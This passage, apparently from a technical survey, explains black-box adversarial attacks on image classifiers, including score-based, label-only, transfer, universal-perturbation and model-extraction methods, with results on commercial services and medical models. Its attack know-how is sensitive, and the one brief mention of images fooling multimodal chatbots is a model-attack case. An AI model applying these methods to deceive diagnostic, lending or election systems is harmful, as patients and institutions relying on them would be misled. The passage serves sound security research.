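On a 224 × 224 image, the first squares are about 50 pixels wide. Andriushchenko and colleagues explain that squares work well because the networks they attacked scan an image with small square filters, and a square block of changed pixels completely fills more of these filters than any other shape of the same area. In their tests on ResNet-50, changing the same number of scattered pixels instead of a square raised the mean number of queries from 73 to 339. The random stripes also help. They were enough for at least half of the images on VGG-16, where the median was a single query.

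The table gives the original ImageNet results for these attacks. The budget was one million queries for NES, 10,000 rounds for SimBA and 10,000 queries for Square Attack.

| Attack | Model | Type | Size of change | Success rate | Median queries |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| NES | Inception v3 | Targeted | L∞ up to 0.05 | 99.2% | 11,550 |
| SimBA | ResNet-50 | Untargeted | Mean L2 of 3.98 | 98.6% | 944 |
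| SimBA-DCT | ResNet-50 | Untargeted | Mean L2 of 3.06 | 97.8% | 582 |
| Square Attack | ResNet-50 | Untargeted | L∞ up to 0.05 | 100.0% | 11 |
| Square Attack | ResNet-50 | Untargeted | L2 up to 5 | 99.3% | 170 |

The drop from 11,550 queries to 11 greatly overstates the progress, because the 11,550 figure is for NES in targeted attacks on a different model. *Simple Black-box Adversarial Attacks* compared NES with SimBA in targeted attacks and found that NES used 20,614 queries on average, 2.6 times SimBA's 7,899.

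Counting only successes also distorts the comparison between SimBA-DCT and Square Attack. When Andriushchenko and colleagues ran both on ResNet-50 with an L2 limit of 5, SimBA-DCT averaged 582 queries per successful attack and Square Attack averaged 616. But SimBA-DCT failed on 12.7% of the images, compared with 0.7% for Square Attack. Counting each failure as 10,000 queries raises the means to about 1,780 for SimBA-DCT and 680 for Square Attack.

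Random search can beat white-box attacks when a model's gradients are misleading. At an L2 limit of 2, one handwritten-digit classifier trained to resist attacks still classified 59.8% of digits correctly under a standard gradient-based attack with 100 restarts, but only 16.7% under Square Attack, which uses random search.

### Bayesian optimization

Bayesian optimization keeps all past queries, whereas the methods above make little use of them once the image has moved. It fits a statistical model to every score so far and uses it to predict the score of any untried input, along with a measure of uncertainty. The attack then queries the input with the best combination of predicted score and uncertainty, adds the resulting score to its data, refits the model and repeats. Early queries tend to explore uncertain regions, and later ones concentrate where success looks likely.

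*Query-limited Black-box Attacks to Classifiers* (Suya, Tian and colleagues, 2017) tested a score-based attack on spam filters trained for the study on 55 numerical features of each email. With the total change to those features capped at 10, the attack on a neural network took 16 queries on average, while random search took more than 400. A single two-sided finite-difference estimate of the gradient would have taken 110. Random search was a weak baseline, though, because it drew each attempt independently, whereas SimBA and Square Attack build on earlier attempts.

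Bayesian optimization usually performs worse as the number of dimensions grows, and Suya, Tian and colleagues had not yet established whether their attack would work on images. Andriushchenko and colleagues describe Bayesian optimization as competitive only when queries are few, and even within the first 200 queries Square Attack had higher success rates on all three of their ImageNet models. The number of dimensions in a financial record is closer to that of the spam data than to that of a photograph, so the method may work better on financial records than on images.

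### GSBA^K and STROKE

Two recent attacks show how the figures have changed. Both sets of results come from research models that classify everyday photographs.

GSBA^K, from 2025, combines score-based gradient estimates with a search along the decision boundary, the surface where the model's label changes. It first estimates a gradient from 30 noisy copies of the image, using only broad wave patterns, and follows it until the label changes. A binary search then finds the boundary. From there, the attack estimates a new gradient, uses it to look along a semicircular path for a boundary point closer to the original image, and repeats. Reza and colleagues compared it with Square Attack on ResNet-50, using 1,000 images for each type of attack:

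| Type | L2 limit | Query budget | GSBA^K success | Square Attack success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untargeted | 1 | 1,000 | 29.2% | 26.5% |
| Untargeted | 1 | 10,000 | 76.8% | 58.1% |
| Untargeted | 4 | 1,000 | 74.9% | 75.2% |
| Untargeted | 4 | 10,000 | 99.6% | 98.8% |
| Targeted | 2 | 10,000 | 23.4% | 8.1% |
| Targeted | 4 | 10,000 | 71.6% | 35.5% |
| Targeted | 4 | 40,000 | 98.6% | 79.6% |

With 1,000 queries, or when an untargeted attack is allowed large changes, the newer attack is hardly better than the 2019 one. It is much better at targeted attacks and when only very small changes are allowed. A change with an L2 norm of 1, spread evenly over an image of this size, alters each value by 0.0026, which is less than one step on the usual 256-level scale.

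The K in GSBA^K refers to the goal of pushing the correct label out of the model's top K labels, which is harder than pushing it out of first place and matters for services that return several labels. With an L2 limit of 2 and 10,000 queries, GSBA^K succeeded on 94.6% of images when it only had to push the correct label out of first place, and on 72.3% when it had to push it out of the top four.

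*STROKE* (Gupta, Pandya and colleagues, October 2026) makes visible changes instead of faint ones, drawing thin colored rectangles on the image, typically 24 pixels long and one or two wide. For each new stroke, the attack tries 25 random positions, angles and colors and keeps the best. Once the strokes cover a set share of the image, it removes them one at a time and looks for better replacements. About 21 strokes fit within 2% coverage of a 224 × 224 image. The table gives results for 500 ImageNet images per model, at a nominal coverage of 2% and a budget of 10,000 queries. The means count each failed attack as 10,000 queries.

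| Model | Untargeted success | Mean queries | Targeted success | Mean queries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 98.4% | 796 | 43.0% | 7,544 |
| VGG-16 | 100.0% | 176 | 80.0% | 4,417 |
| ViT-B/16 | 95.2% | 1,131 | 70.8% | 5,684 |

The 2% is an average over all the images in a batch, so the strokes on a particular image may cover more. Attacks with a strict limit on every image therefore face a slightly harder task. These query counts are not comparable with Square Attack's mean of 73 on ResNet-50, because Square Attack can change every pixel slightly, while STROKE changes a few pixels by any amount.

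STROKE's clearest advantage is computing time. Gupta and colleagues ran it and an earlier patch attack, IMPACT, against ResNet-50 on the same hardware. The two needed similar numbers of queries (796 for STROKE and 839 for IMPACT), but STROKE took 0.22 seconds per image while IMPACT took 22.5. The difference would matter little against a live product, where waiting for the answers would probably take much longer than the computing.

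The strokes are much less effective when a camera captures the altered images. In a preliminary test with a phone camera 20 centimeters away, STROKE's success rate fell from 99% to 46%, and IMPACT's fell from 85% to 52%.

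## Attacks that see only the final decision

An attacker who sees only "approve" or "decline" has no scores to compare, but can move the original input in a fixed direction until the decision changes and measure how far it moved. Label-only attacks search for a direction in which that distance is short.

### Measuring distance with labels

Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Gradient Structure Estimation under Label-Only Oracles via Spectral Sensitivity*, the current version of their paper on DPAttack, write the distance as

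g(v) = min{r > 0 : F(x + r·v) ≠ y}

Here x is the original input, y is its correct label, v is a direction and F gives the model's predicted label. The distance g(v) from x to the decision boundary along v is the smallest step that changes the predicted label.

For the declined applicant with income 0.50 and debt 0.52, the distance to approval is 0.02 if the attacker only lowers debt and 0.025 if the attacker only raises income. If the attacker raises both by the same amount, the lender never approves, so there is no distance to measure.

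An attacker who doesn't know that the necessary cut is 0.02 can find it by binary search. The lender would approve the application if it showed no debt, so the cut lies between 0 and 0.52.

| Query | Cut in debt | Answer | Range that remains |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.2600 | Approve | 0 to 0.2600 |
| 2 | 0.1300 | Approve | 0 to 0.1300 |
| 3 | 0.0650 | Approve | 0 to 0.0650 |
| 4 | 0.0325 | Approve | 0 to 0.0325 |
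| 5 | 0.0163 | Decline | 0.0163 to 0.0325 |
| 6 | 0.0244 | Approve | 0.0163 to 0.0244 |
| 7 | 0.0203 | Approve | 0.0163 to 0.0203 |
| 8 | 0.0183 | Decline | 0.0183 to 0.0203 |

Each query in the binary search halves the range that contains the decision boundary. Ten queries are enough to locate the boundary to within 0.001 on a scale from 0 to 1, because 2¹⁰ is 1,024. In a more complicated model, the line being searched may cross the boundary several times, and binary search can then find a crossing that isn't the nearest.

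Finding a good direction is much harder than measuring one. If the boundary is flat, then

g(v) = R / cos θ

where R is the shortest L2 distance to the boundary in any direction and θ is the angle between v and the gradient. For the loan applicant, R is 0.0156, which is only a little less than the 0.02 for debt alone. But a color image of 224 × 224 pixels has 150,528 values, and a random direction in so many dimensions is almost at right angles to the gradient. Its cosine is typically about 1/388, so the boundary would be nearly 400 times as far away as in the best direction, if it stayed flat for that long.

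### Boundary Attack

Early label-only attacks worked only on simple models, such as linear ones. Brendel, Rauber and Bethge (2017), in *Decision-Based Adversarial Attacks*, introduced the first that was effective on large image classifiers. Their Boundary Attack starts with an image that the model already gets "wrong", which can be random noise, and moves it toward the original in a random walk:

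1. Take a small random step sideways, which leaves the distance to the original unchanged, and query the model.
2. If the label is still wrong, take a small step toward the original and query again.
3. Keep the new image if the label is still wrong. Otherwise, go back and try another random step.

The attack adjusts its step size as it runs. Close to a flat boundary, about half of the sideways steps should leave the input misclassified. If far fewer do, the boundary curves within the length of a step, so the attack takes shorter steps. It stops when it can no longer get closer to the original input.

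Boundary Attack's results were about as good as those of white-box attacks. On ResNet-50, its typical change to an image was smaller than that of Carlini and Wagner's attack and slightly larger than that of DeepFool, both white-box methods. But Boundary Attack needed about 1.2 million queries per image to finish, averaged over 20 images. Google Cloud Vision allowed 1,800 requests per minute in 2019, and at that rate one image would take 11 hours.

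An attacker can stop much earlier if the change only has to be hard to see. In one targeted example, Brendel and colleagues started with a photograph of a Dalmatian and moved it toward one of a cat. After about 10,000 queries, a person would clearly see a cat, but the model still labeled the image a Dalmatian.

### HopSkipJump

Boundary Attack learns little from the steps it rejects. HopSkipJump, from Chen, Jordan and Wainwright (2019), in *HopSkipJumpAttack*, uses both the accepted and the rejected steps to estimate which way the boundary faces. At a point x on the boundary, it adds B small random changes and calculates

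direction ≈ (1/B) × Σ φ(x + δu_b) × u_b

where u_b is a random direction, δ is a small step size, and φ is +1 if the label is one the attacker wants and −1 if it isn't. A direction that gives an unwanted label therefore counts in reverse.

In the loan example, the attacker has reached the boundary at income 0.50 and debt 0.50. The first random direction is +1 for income and +0.5 for debt. A small step that way gets "approve", so the attacker keeps the direction unchanged. The second is −0.5 for income and +1 for debt. It gets "decline", so the attacker reverses it to +0.5 and −1. The average is +0.75 for income and −0.25 for debt. The signs are right, but the true ratio is 4 to −5, so the estimated direction is 33 degrees off. With confidence scores, the same two directions gave the exact ratio. A label shows only which side of the boundary a step landed on, so HopSkipJump has to average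 over many more directions, starting with 100 by default.

This works only near the boundary. Further away, every small step would get the same label, and the average would be a random direction.

In each round, HopSkipJump estimates the direction, moves along it into the region with the wrong label, and then uses binary search along the line back to the original to find the boundary again. If the first move is too long and lands outside that region, the attack shortens it. A separate version for L∞ moves every pixel value by the same amount, up or down according to the sign of the estimate.

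In tests by Debenedetti and colleagues, HopSkipJump reached the same L2 distance as Boundary Attack with less than half as many queries.

### RayS

RayS does not estimate the slope. It relies on the observation that the best changes in L∞ attacks tend to shift every value by the full amount allowed. The attacker then only has to choose whether each value goes up or down, so a direction is a list of plus and minus signs.

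RayS starts with a plus sign for every value and measures the distance to the boundary by binary search. It then divides the list of signs into two blocks and flips all the signs in one block at a time. If a flip brings the boundary closer, RayS keeps it. Next it tries four blocks, then eight, and so on. An image with 150,528 values would take 18 rounds to reach single values, but most attacks succeed long before that.

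For the loan applicant, the starting direction raises both income and debt, and the lender never approves the loan along it. Flipping the sign for debt gives a distance of 0.011, because income now rises while debt falls, and both changes favor approval. No smaller L∞ change would get this applicant approved.

Large blocks save queries because neighboring pixels often need to change in the same direction. Liu and colleagues show that, under certain assumptions, this search gradually approximates the signs of the true gradient. The fast gradient sign method, a standard white-box attack, uses those signs to alter an image in a single step.

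### ADBA

RayS measures distances more precisely than it needs to, because an attacker choosing between two directions only has to know which one reaches the boundary first. *ADBA* (Wang, Zuo and colleagues, 2024) uses this fact to replace most of the binary searches.

Suppose the best direction so far changes the label at a distance of 0.40, and flipping two different blocks gives two candidates. Their boundary distances are 0.31 and 0.22, but the attacker doesn't know this. ADBA tests both at 0.40, and both change the label. At 0.20, neither does. At 0.30, only the second does, so the second is better. The comparison took six queries, whereas measuring both distances to within 0.001 would have taken about 20. The attacker doesn't yet know that the second direction would also work at 0.22, but later rounds can reduce the distance from 0.30.

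If neither candidate works at the current best distance, ADBA drops both after two queries.

The number of queries depends on which distances the attack tests. Let a be the probability that a candidate's boundary lies within the tested distance. If the two candidates are independent, the chance that exactly one of them works is

2a(1 − a)

The chance that a test separates the candidates is highest when a is one half, where it equals one half. ADBA should therefore test the median of the likely distances, which isn't necessarily the midpoint of the range. Separating the candidates then takes two tests on average. Each test uses two queries, so a comparison should take about four queries.

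On six ImageNet models, Wang and colleagues measured 3.4 to 3.9 queries per comparison when ADBA used the median and 4.3 to 4.8 when it used the midpoint. The median version needed more comparisons because each one reduced the distance by less, but it still used fewer queries in total. On ResNet-50, with 1,000 images, an L∞ limit of 0.05 and a budget of 10,000 queries, it succeeded on 99.3% of images with a mean of 686 queries, while RayS succeeded on 98.8% with a mean of 1,244.

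### DPAttack

RayS and ADBA start with a plus sign for every pixel value, which brightens the whole image. DPAttack starts with a pattern based on the image itself.

The method divides the image into small square tiles and breaks each tile down into wave patterns, from broad to fine. It measures how much the strength of each pattern varies from tile to tile, generates random noise with the same variation, and keeps only the sign of each noise value. These steps require no queries. The idea is that models tend to be sensitive to the wave patterns that vary most in ordinary images.

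The evidence for that explanation is mixed. On ResNet-50, the correlation between sensitivity and variation was above 0.9 for the two color channels but only 0.03 for brightness, and models are much more sensitive to changes in brightness than in color. The starting pattern still works well, with a mean L∞ distance to the boundary of 0.078 on ResNet-50, compared with 0.354 for ADBA's start and 0.518 for RayS's. With a limit of 0.05, the attack is close to succeeding on many images before the search begins.

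DPAttack also checks a second starting pattern, made of randomly colored squares, and uses whichever is closer to the decision boundary. Testing the two side by side, much as ADBA does, takes about 13 queries instead of 20.

DPAttack also improves the choice of blocks by cutting them where the signs in its starting pattern change. RayS and ADBA cut the list of signs at fixed places, so a block can contain both values that should flip and values that should stay. If flipping 10 of the values would help and flipping another 8 would do equal harm per value, flipping the whole block gains only as much as flipping 2. Cutting at sign changes also leaves fewer pieces to search. An ImageNet image with tiles of 8 × 8 pixels has about 11,000 pieces, instead of about 150,000 separate values.

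DPAttack benefits most from its better start when queries are few, and its better blocks become more important as the query budget grows. On ViT-B/32, a different type of network, replacing those blocks with ADBA's reduced DPAttack's success rate by only 0.5 percentage points at a budget of 50 queries, but by 11 points at 300.

### The methods compared on ImageNet

The ImageNet test in which DPAttack outperformed BouT and TtBA (200 images, ResNet-50, L∞ limit of 0.05) also included HopSkipJump, RayS and ADBA. An attack succeeded if it caused any wrong label. The DPAttack column again shows the self-tuning version.

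| Query budget | HopSkipJump | RayS | ADBA | DPAttack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 6.0% | 16.5% | 22.5% | 55.0% |
| 100 | 15.0% | 25.0% | 49.5% | 66.0% |
| 300 | 20.0% | 54.0% | 79.5% | 83.5% |
| 1,000 | 20.5% | 89.5% | 93.5% | 97.5% |
| 5,000 | 21.0% | 100.0% | 100.0% | 100.0% |

DPAttack, the newer method, leads ADBA by a wide margin at 50 queries but by only eight images out of 200 at 1,000 queries. It therefore helps mainly when queries are scarce.

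Results also depend heavily on the model. On six other ImageNet models, DPAttack's success rate at 50 queries ranged from 18.5% to 65.0%. It beat ADBA on all six at that budget, but not always at 500 queries. On ConvNeXt, for example, ADBA reached 72.5% and the self-tuning DPAttack reached 68.0%.

Query counts can differ even between tests on ResNet-50, because several trained versions of it exist. RayS needed a mean of 1,244 queries in the tests by Wang and colleagues but 522 in those by Liu and colleagues, although the L∞ limit was the same and the attack succeeded on almost every image in both. Wang and colleagues used the latest weights from a public library, which may have been harder to attack.

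### HopSkipJump and the L∞ limit

HopSkipJump's scores in the table are so low that the test may have disadvantaged it. RayS and ADBA search only for changes that suit an L∞ limit, and DPAttack is designed mainly for one. HopSkipJump is more general, although it also has an L∞ version.

Liu and colleagues also ran a test with an L2 limit of 5, and HopSkipJump did no better. It succeeded on 9.5% of images within 1,000 queries and 10.0% within 5,000. DPAttack with a fixed tile size reached 44.5% and 67.5% at the same query limits. Tangent Attack, which is designed for L2, started slowly but reached 61.5% at 5,000 queries, so the L2 limit did help some of the other attacks.

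The two limits aren't equivalent, however. Shifting all 150,528 values by 0.05 gives an L2 distance of 19.4, so an L2 limit of 5 is much stricter for changes spread over the whole image. HopSkipJump's lower score under L2 therefore doesn't show that it is worse suited to that measure.

Small budgets don't explain the result either, because Liu and colleagues reduced HopSkipJump's batch size when the budget was small. Its usual batch of 100 random directions would have used up a budget of 50 queries before the attack made any progress.

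HopSkipJump did better under L∞ in other tests. In the tests by Debenedetti and colleagues, it brought the perturbation within 8/255 (about 0.031) for half of the images in roughly 3,600 queries. In the test by Liu and colleagues, only 21.0% met the looser limit of 0.05 after 5,000 queries, and the rate hardly rose after the first 300. Wang and colleagues report 12.7% after 10,000. The groups may have used different models, settings or versions of the attack.

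The 20.5% result at 1,000 queries is therefore a poor guide to HopSkipJump's general performance. There is better evidence that HopSkipJump needs more queries than RayS under L∞, because RayS needed only about a tenth as many in tests by Debenedetti and colleagues.

The ranking can also change when the input is small. Liu and colleagues tested two models on CIFAR-10, whose images have 3,072 values, with the same L∞ limit of 0.05. At 50 queries, HopSkipJump succeeded on 24.5% and 27.0% of images, compared with 13.0% and 10.0% for ADBA. By 1,000 queries, ADBA was ahead again, with at least 97% on both models, while HopSkipJump stayed below 50%. A loan record may have only 20 values, so a ranking from ImageNet is weak evidence of which attack would need the fewest queries there.

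### Tests on live image-labeling services

Brendel and colleagues tried Boundary Attack on two live Clarifai models, one that recognizes more than 500 brands and one that recognizes more than 10,000 celebrities. The attack used only the name each model ranked first. It succeeded on the five examples they show for each model, but these models were harder to attack than research models. The typical change to a pixel was roughly 100 to 300 times as large, and in some images it was visible as slight noise.

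The 2026 results look far more favorable to the attacker. Liu and colleagues used random ImageNet photographs to test DPAttack on four commercial services, from Google, Baidu, Tencent and Imagga. At an L∞ limit of 0.05, it succeeded on 75% to 100% of the images, depending on the service, using an average of about 20 queries. At Google's 2019 price, 20 queries would cost three cents. ADBA, the only other method in the test, had lower success rates and needed tens or hundreds of queries.

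These figures are hard to interpret precisely. Liu and colleagues generally use 200 images per test, but they don't say how many they used on the commercial services. If they used only 20, a result of 75% could reflect a true rate anywhere from about 53% to 89%. They also give no query cap for these tests, and their average of 20 queries covers only successful attacks, so we can't tell how many queries the failed ones used.

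The results also don't carry over directly to a model that diagnoses disease, partly because it may have far fewer labels. ImageNet photographs include many breeds of dog, and a service that labels everyday objects may score "husky" only slightly higher than "malamute", so a tiny change to the image can swap them. With thousands of labels, there are many such neighbors, and the attack needs to reach only the nearest. A model that sorts X-rays into "pneumonia" and "no pneumonia" has just one boundary, and a clear case may be far from it.

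These tests counted any change in the top label as a success, even if the new label was nearly a synonym of the old one. But someone who wants to turn a cancer diagnosis into a clean result gains nothing if the model names a different type of cancer. When there are several possible diagnoses, that person needs a targeted attack, which steers an image toward a particular label. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that their starting pattern may be of limited help in such attacks.

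DPAttack's quick start also depends on the statistics of everyday color photographs. An X-ray has no color and a different mix of broad and fine detail, so the same kind of noise might start much further from the boundary. Liu and colleagues tested DPAttack on one set of medical images, which showed tissue samples, and its success rate within 50 queries was lower than on ResNet-50 with ImageNet.

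## Attacks that need few or no queries to the target

A transfer attack can send the target only the finished adversarial input. Other attacks query the target heavily at the start and then reuse the result on many inputs.

### Building the change on a surrogate

Suppose the attacker can't query the lender but has several thousand loan records from elsewhere, showing who repaid. The attacker trains a surrogate model on these records, calculates its gradient, changes the application in that direction and submits the result to the lender.

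The lender's hidden weights are 4 for income and −5 for debt. If the surrogate's weights are 3 and −6, a change with an L2 size of 0.02 along its gradient raises income by 0.009 and lowers debt by 0.018. That raises the lender's z from −0.1 to 0.025, so the lender approves. If the records came from a very different population and gave the surrogate weights of 6 and −1, a change of the same size would mostly raise income. The lender's z would reach only −0.005, so the lender would decline.

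In general, a change of L2 size ε along the surrogate's gradient raises the target's z by about

ε × ‖g‖ × cos θ

where ‖g‖ is the length of the target's own gradient (6.4 for the lender) and θ is the angle between the two gradients. The cosine is 0.98 for the good surrogate and 0.74 for the poor one. *Why Do Adversarial Attacks Transfer?* (2018) identifies both factors: transfer works best when the gradients point the same way and the target's output responds strongly to its inputs.

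An attack can overfit a neural network surrogate. Wang, Ge and colleagues (2026) tested more than 100 transfer attacks in *Devling into Adversarial Transferability on Image Classification*. For untargeted attacks, they generated perturbations on ResNet-50, with an L∞ limit of 16/255 (about 0.063), and tested them on other ImageNet models. The table gives four of the success rates.

| Method | ResNet-50 (the surrogate) | VGG-16 | ViT |
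|---|---|---|---|
| One gradient step | 49.2% | 54.6% | 11.9% |
| Ten smaller steps | 99.6% | 36.5% | 7.5% |
| Ten steps with momentum | 99.9% | 57.9% | 14.5% |
| OPS | 99.8% | 98.8% | 90.6% |

Ten-step attacks fool the surrogate far more often than one-step attacks but transfer less well. Momentum carries part of each step into the next, which reduces the influence of some of the surrogate's peculiarities. OPS applies random transformations and small random changes while calculating the gradient, so the result has to work on many variants of the surrogate. A 90.6% success rate with no feedback from the target is very high, but the surrogate and the targets were all trained on ImageNet. An outsider attacking a hospital's model may not have a surrogate trained on the same data.

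Attackers can also design one change to fool several surrogates at once, which favors weaknesses that the surrogates share. *Laundering AI Authority with Adversarial Examples* (2026) describes images made this way using public CLIP models, which match pictures to text. The images fooled live commercial products, including Grok 4.2 and ChatGPT 5.4 Thinking, which both confidently stated that an original photograph and its altered version showed different people. *When Background Matters* (2026) applies transfer attacks to medical models that answer in text.

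### Why errors carry over

Attacks are usually thought to transfer between models because models trained on similar data for the same task end up with similar decision boundaries. Bortsova, González-Gonzalo and colleagues (2020), in *Adversarial Attack Vulnerability of Medical Image Analysis Systems*, cite earlier measurements in which the boundaries of different models were, on average, closer to each other than to the data. A change that pushes an image across one model's boundary will therefore often push it across another's.

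*Why Does Robustness Reduce Superposition?* (2026) summarizes an influential 2019 account of what the models have in common. In this account, models rely partly on "non-robust features", patterns that predict the label well on ordinary data but don't survive small changes. An example would be a faint texture that happens to be more common in scans of sick patients. Two models trained on those scans could both learn to use the texture, and the same change to a scan would then mislead both.

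Stevinson, Prieto and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Vulnerability from Interference Between Features in Superposition*, forced small networks to store their categories in fewer dimensions than there were categories. The categories then overlapped, so evidence for one also shifted the scores of others, which attacks could exploit. When the inputs were uncorrelated, each network arranged its categories differently, and only 5% of attacks transferred between networks. When correlations in the data pushed the networks toward nearly the same arrangement, 98% transferred. When the networks had as many dimensions as categories, none of 1,000 attacks succeeded, even on the network they were built for.

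Stevinson and colleagues also found consistent arrangements in image classifiers trained from different random starts, but they measured transfer only in the small networks. They regard overlap as one cause among several. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition* (2025) argues that overlap may be the main cause, but acknowledges that no explanation of adversarial examples is widely accepted.

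### When transfer fails

Bortsova and colleagues measured how much transfer depends on the attacker having the same data and architecture as the target. They trained research models on three kinds of medical image and split each training set into halves with no patients in common. The attacks sent no queries to the target and changed each pixel value by at most 0.01 on a scale from 0 to 1.

The table shows the target's AUC, which is the probability that the target model ranks a random diseased image above a random healthy one. A perfect model scores 1 and guessing scores 0.5. A score below 0.5 means the attack has made the ranking worse than chance.

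| Surrogate | Retinal photographs | Chest X-rays | Lymph-node tissue |
|---|---|---|---|
| No attack | 0.86 | 0.75 | 0.87 |
| Same architecture, same data | 0.44 | 0.48 | 0.41 |
| Same architecture, different data | 0.56 | 0.56 | 0.67 |
| Different architecture, same data | 0.55 | 0.64 | 0.71 |
| Different architecture, different data | 0.66 | 0.65 | 0.74 |

With both differences, the attacks did much less damage, even though the "different" data came from the same source. An attacker with scans from another hospital and another make of scanner would probably do worse. But Bortsova and colleagues used two basic attacks, and newer ones transfer better.

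These models started from random weights. Many developers instead start from a network trained on ImageNet photographs, which can make attacks transfer much more easily. On retinal photographs, when both the target and the surrogate started this way, the target's AUC fell from 0.94 to 0.00 if they shared an architecture and to 0.24 if they didn't. A small private training set gave such a target little protection. The AUC of one trained on about 3,900 retinal images fell from 0.88 to 0.13 when the surrogate had the same architecture but different training data. On tissue images, where ImageNet training didn't improve accuracy, it generally made transfer harder in the main experiment.

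Pre-trained surrogates also gave mixed results against live products. In tests by Mao and colleagues, they helped attacks on services that classify gender. They also helped targeted attacks on services that label objects, but made untargeted attacks on those services less successful.

An attacker who doesn't know the target's architecture can't count on having a surrogate that closely matches it. *Defense That Attacks* reports strong transfer between related models such as DenseNet-121 and DenseNet-201, but recommends against assuming that an attacker will have such a close match. *Black-Box Adversarial Example Attacks on Machine Learning based Election Systems* (2026) reports a transfer rate of only 0.6% between two models that read ballots. A low transfer rate doesn't prove that the target is robust, because the surrogate may be a poor match, as *What Makes Adversarial Examples Transfer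 Across Deepfake Detectors?* (2026) points out.

High transfer rates can mislead too. *Beyond Attack Success Rate* (Curl, Ampomah and colleagues, 2026) reports average transfer rates from 52.8% to 100% on four sets of medical images. But the study used ImageNet models without training them on medical images, and a 16-fold increase in the perturbation budget barely changed the results. Many of the "successes" may be errors that the models would have made without an attack.

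### One change for many images

A universal perturbation is a single change that alters the predictions for many different inputs. Koga and Takemoto (2021), in *Simple black-box universal adversarial attacks on medical image classification*, extended SimBA to find such changes from confidence scores. SimBA improves a change for one image, whereas their hill-climbing method improves one change for a whole set:

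1. Start with no change, and record the model's score for its predicted label on every image in the set.
2. Pick a random broad wave pattern, add it to the current change, and trim the result to the perturbation budget.
3. Add the new change to every image and query the model on each one.
4. Keep the new change if it lowers the sum of the recorded labels' scores. Otherwise, try subtracting the pattern instead.
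5. Repeat for up to 5,000 rounds, or until every image in the set has a new label.

Some images in the set may get harder to fool in a given round, as long as the total improves.

Each round takes one or two tries, and each try takes one query per image. A search with 1,000 images and 5,000 rounds can therefore use up to 2 × 1,000 × 5,000 = 10 million queries. Koga and Takemoto don't report query counts, so the table gives these calculated maximums. The other figures in the table are ranges over three research models, tested on images that the search had not used.

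| Images | Number in the search | Maximum queries | Predictions changed | Changed by random noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skin lesions | 1,000 | 10 million | 72–79% | 5–14% |
| Retinal scans | 800 | 8 million | 45–75% | 2–4% |
| Chest X-rays | 200 | 2 million | 42–52% | 2–6% |

The change was 4% of the size of an average image for skin lesions and X-rays, and 8% for retinal scans. Koga and Takemoto summarize their success rates as 40% to 90%. This range includes targeted attacks but excludes cases where the change did little better than random noise.

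Half of the X-rays showed pneumonia, and the attack made the models label almost every X-ray as pneumonia. This altered about half of the predictions but would not help an attacker hide the disease. Targeted attacks were also generally better at producing a disease label than a normal one. When the target label was a serious disease, 61% to 98% of images received it. Attempts to make retinal scans look normal did no better than random noise on any of the three models. The same attempt on X-rays worked well on only one model, which labeled 97% of images "normal", compared with about 52% under random noise.

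After the search, each further image needs only the submission itself. If setup takes 10 million queries, the average is 10,001 queries per image for 1,000 images and 11 for a million. A universal change that works on 79% of images would need fewer queries per success than DPAttack (157 on ImageNet) only after about 80,000 images. This comparison is rough because the images and models differ.

Koga and Takemoto argue that needing many queries matters little because the attacker can apply the same change to other images. That is reasonable for someone with licensed software or a very large number of scans, but reuse doesn't help a patient with one scan. At Google's 2019 price for image labeling, 10 million queries would cost $15,000.

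The attacker can use fewer queries by searching with fewer images, but the attack then succeeds less often. With 100 skin images, the maximum falls to 1 million queries. The resulting perturbation changed more than 50% of predictions on two models and about 30% on the third.

### Copying the target

In model extraction, also called model stealing, the attacker queries the target on a set of inputs and trains a copy on the outputs. The attacker can then use the copy as a surrogate to develop attacks offline. Unlike a surrogate trained on independent records, the copy learns to reproduce the target's decisions, including its mistakes.

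*Assessing Risk of Stealing Proprietary Models for Medical Imaging Tasks* (Raj, Swaika and colleagues, 2024) tested model extraction with 5,000 label-only queries. The targets were two research models, one that detected gallbladder cancer in ultrasound images and one that detected COVID-19 in lung ultrasound. The attacker had no access to their training data but could use public images of the same kind, such as 15,800 frames from gallbladder videos.

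Their method, QueryWise, first trains a copy of the target on the 5,000 labeled images. It then trains a second copy on those images and on the many images that the attacker never sent to the target. The first copy and a slowly updated average of the second copy supply estimated labels for the unsent images, and QueryWise ignores those on which the first copy is not confident. This extra training requires no additional queries.

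The gallbladder target was 90.2% accurate, and the best copy reached 77.0%. The same network without QueryWise's second stage reached 71.3%. The published percentages fit a test set of 122 images, on which the gain from the second stage would be seven more images classified correctly. Raj and colleagues point out that the copy was more accurate than two radiologists, who scored 70.0% and 68.3%, but it also raised more false alarms than either.

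The results for COVID-19 were worse. Raj and colleagues report 89.9% accuracy for the target and 63.9% for the QueryWise copy, which recognized only a third of the COVID-19 cases. A copy made with a simpler method was more accurate, at 66.0%, but agreed with the target slightly less often, on 70.6% of images compared with 71.2% for the QueryWise copy. Agreement matters more than accuracy in a surrogate.

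Raj and colleagues didn't use the copies to build adversarial examples, so we don't know how well such attacks would transfer to the target. The gallbladder copy with the highest agreement matched the target on 80.3% of ordinary images, and even full agreement wouldn't guarantee similar gradients. But the 2016 attack on MetaMind's network shows that a copy trained on labels can be good enough for attacks to transfer, at least for simple images.

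If a copy of the target did work, building it would add a modest number of queries per scan. Spread over 100 scans, 5,000 setup queries add 50 to each. *Medical Multimodal Model Stealing Attacks via Adversarial Domain Alignment* (2025) extends model extraction to models that write reports on medical images.

### Contract And Conquer

A transfer attack is not normally guaranteed to work. Chistyakova and Pautov (2026) proved in *Contract And Conquer* that, under certain conditions, combining copying with transfer must find an adversarial example within a fixed number of rounds.

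For each image under attack, the method queries the target on that image and its nearest neighbors in a larger collection, about 300 images in total. It trains a small surrogate on the target's outputs and builds an adversarial example against the surrogate. If the example fails on the target, the method adds it to the training data with the target's output, shrinks the search region around it and retrains the surrogate. The new region's radius is t times the distance between the last two attempts, where t is slightly below 1.

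The proof requires three conditions:

- The surrogate gives the same label as the target on every training image, and half the gap between its top two scores is always greater than some margin m.
- Within the search region, the surrogate's scores never change faster than a fixed rate s.
- In every round, the attack finds an example inside the shrinking region that fools the surrogate.

If r is the L∞ radius of the original search region, the attack must fool the target by round N, where N is the smallest whole number that satisfies

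N ≥ ln(r × s / m) / ln(1/t)

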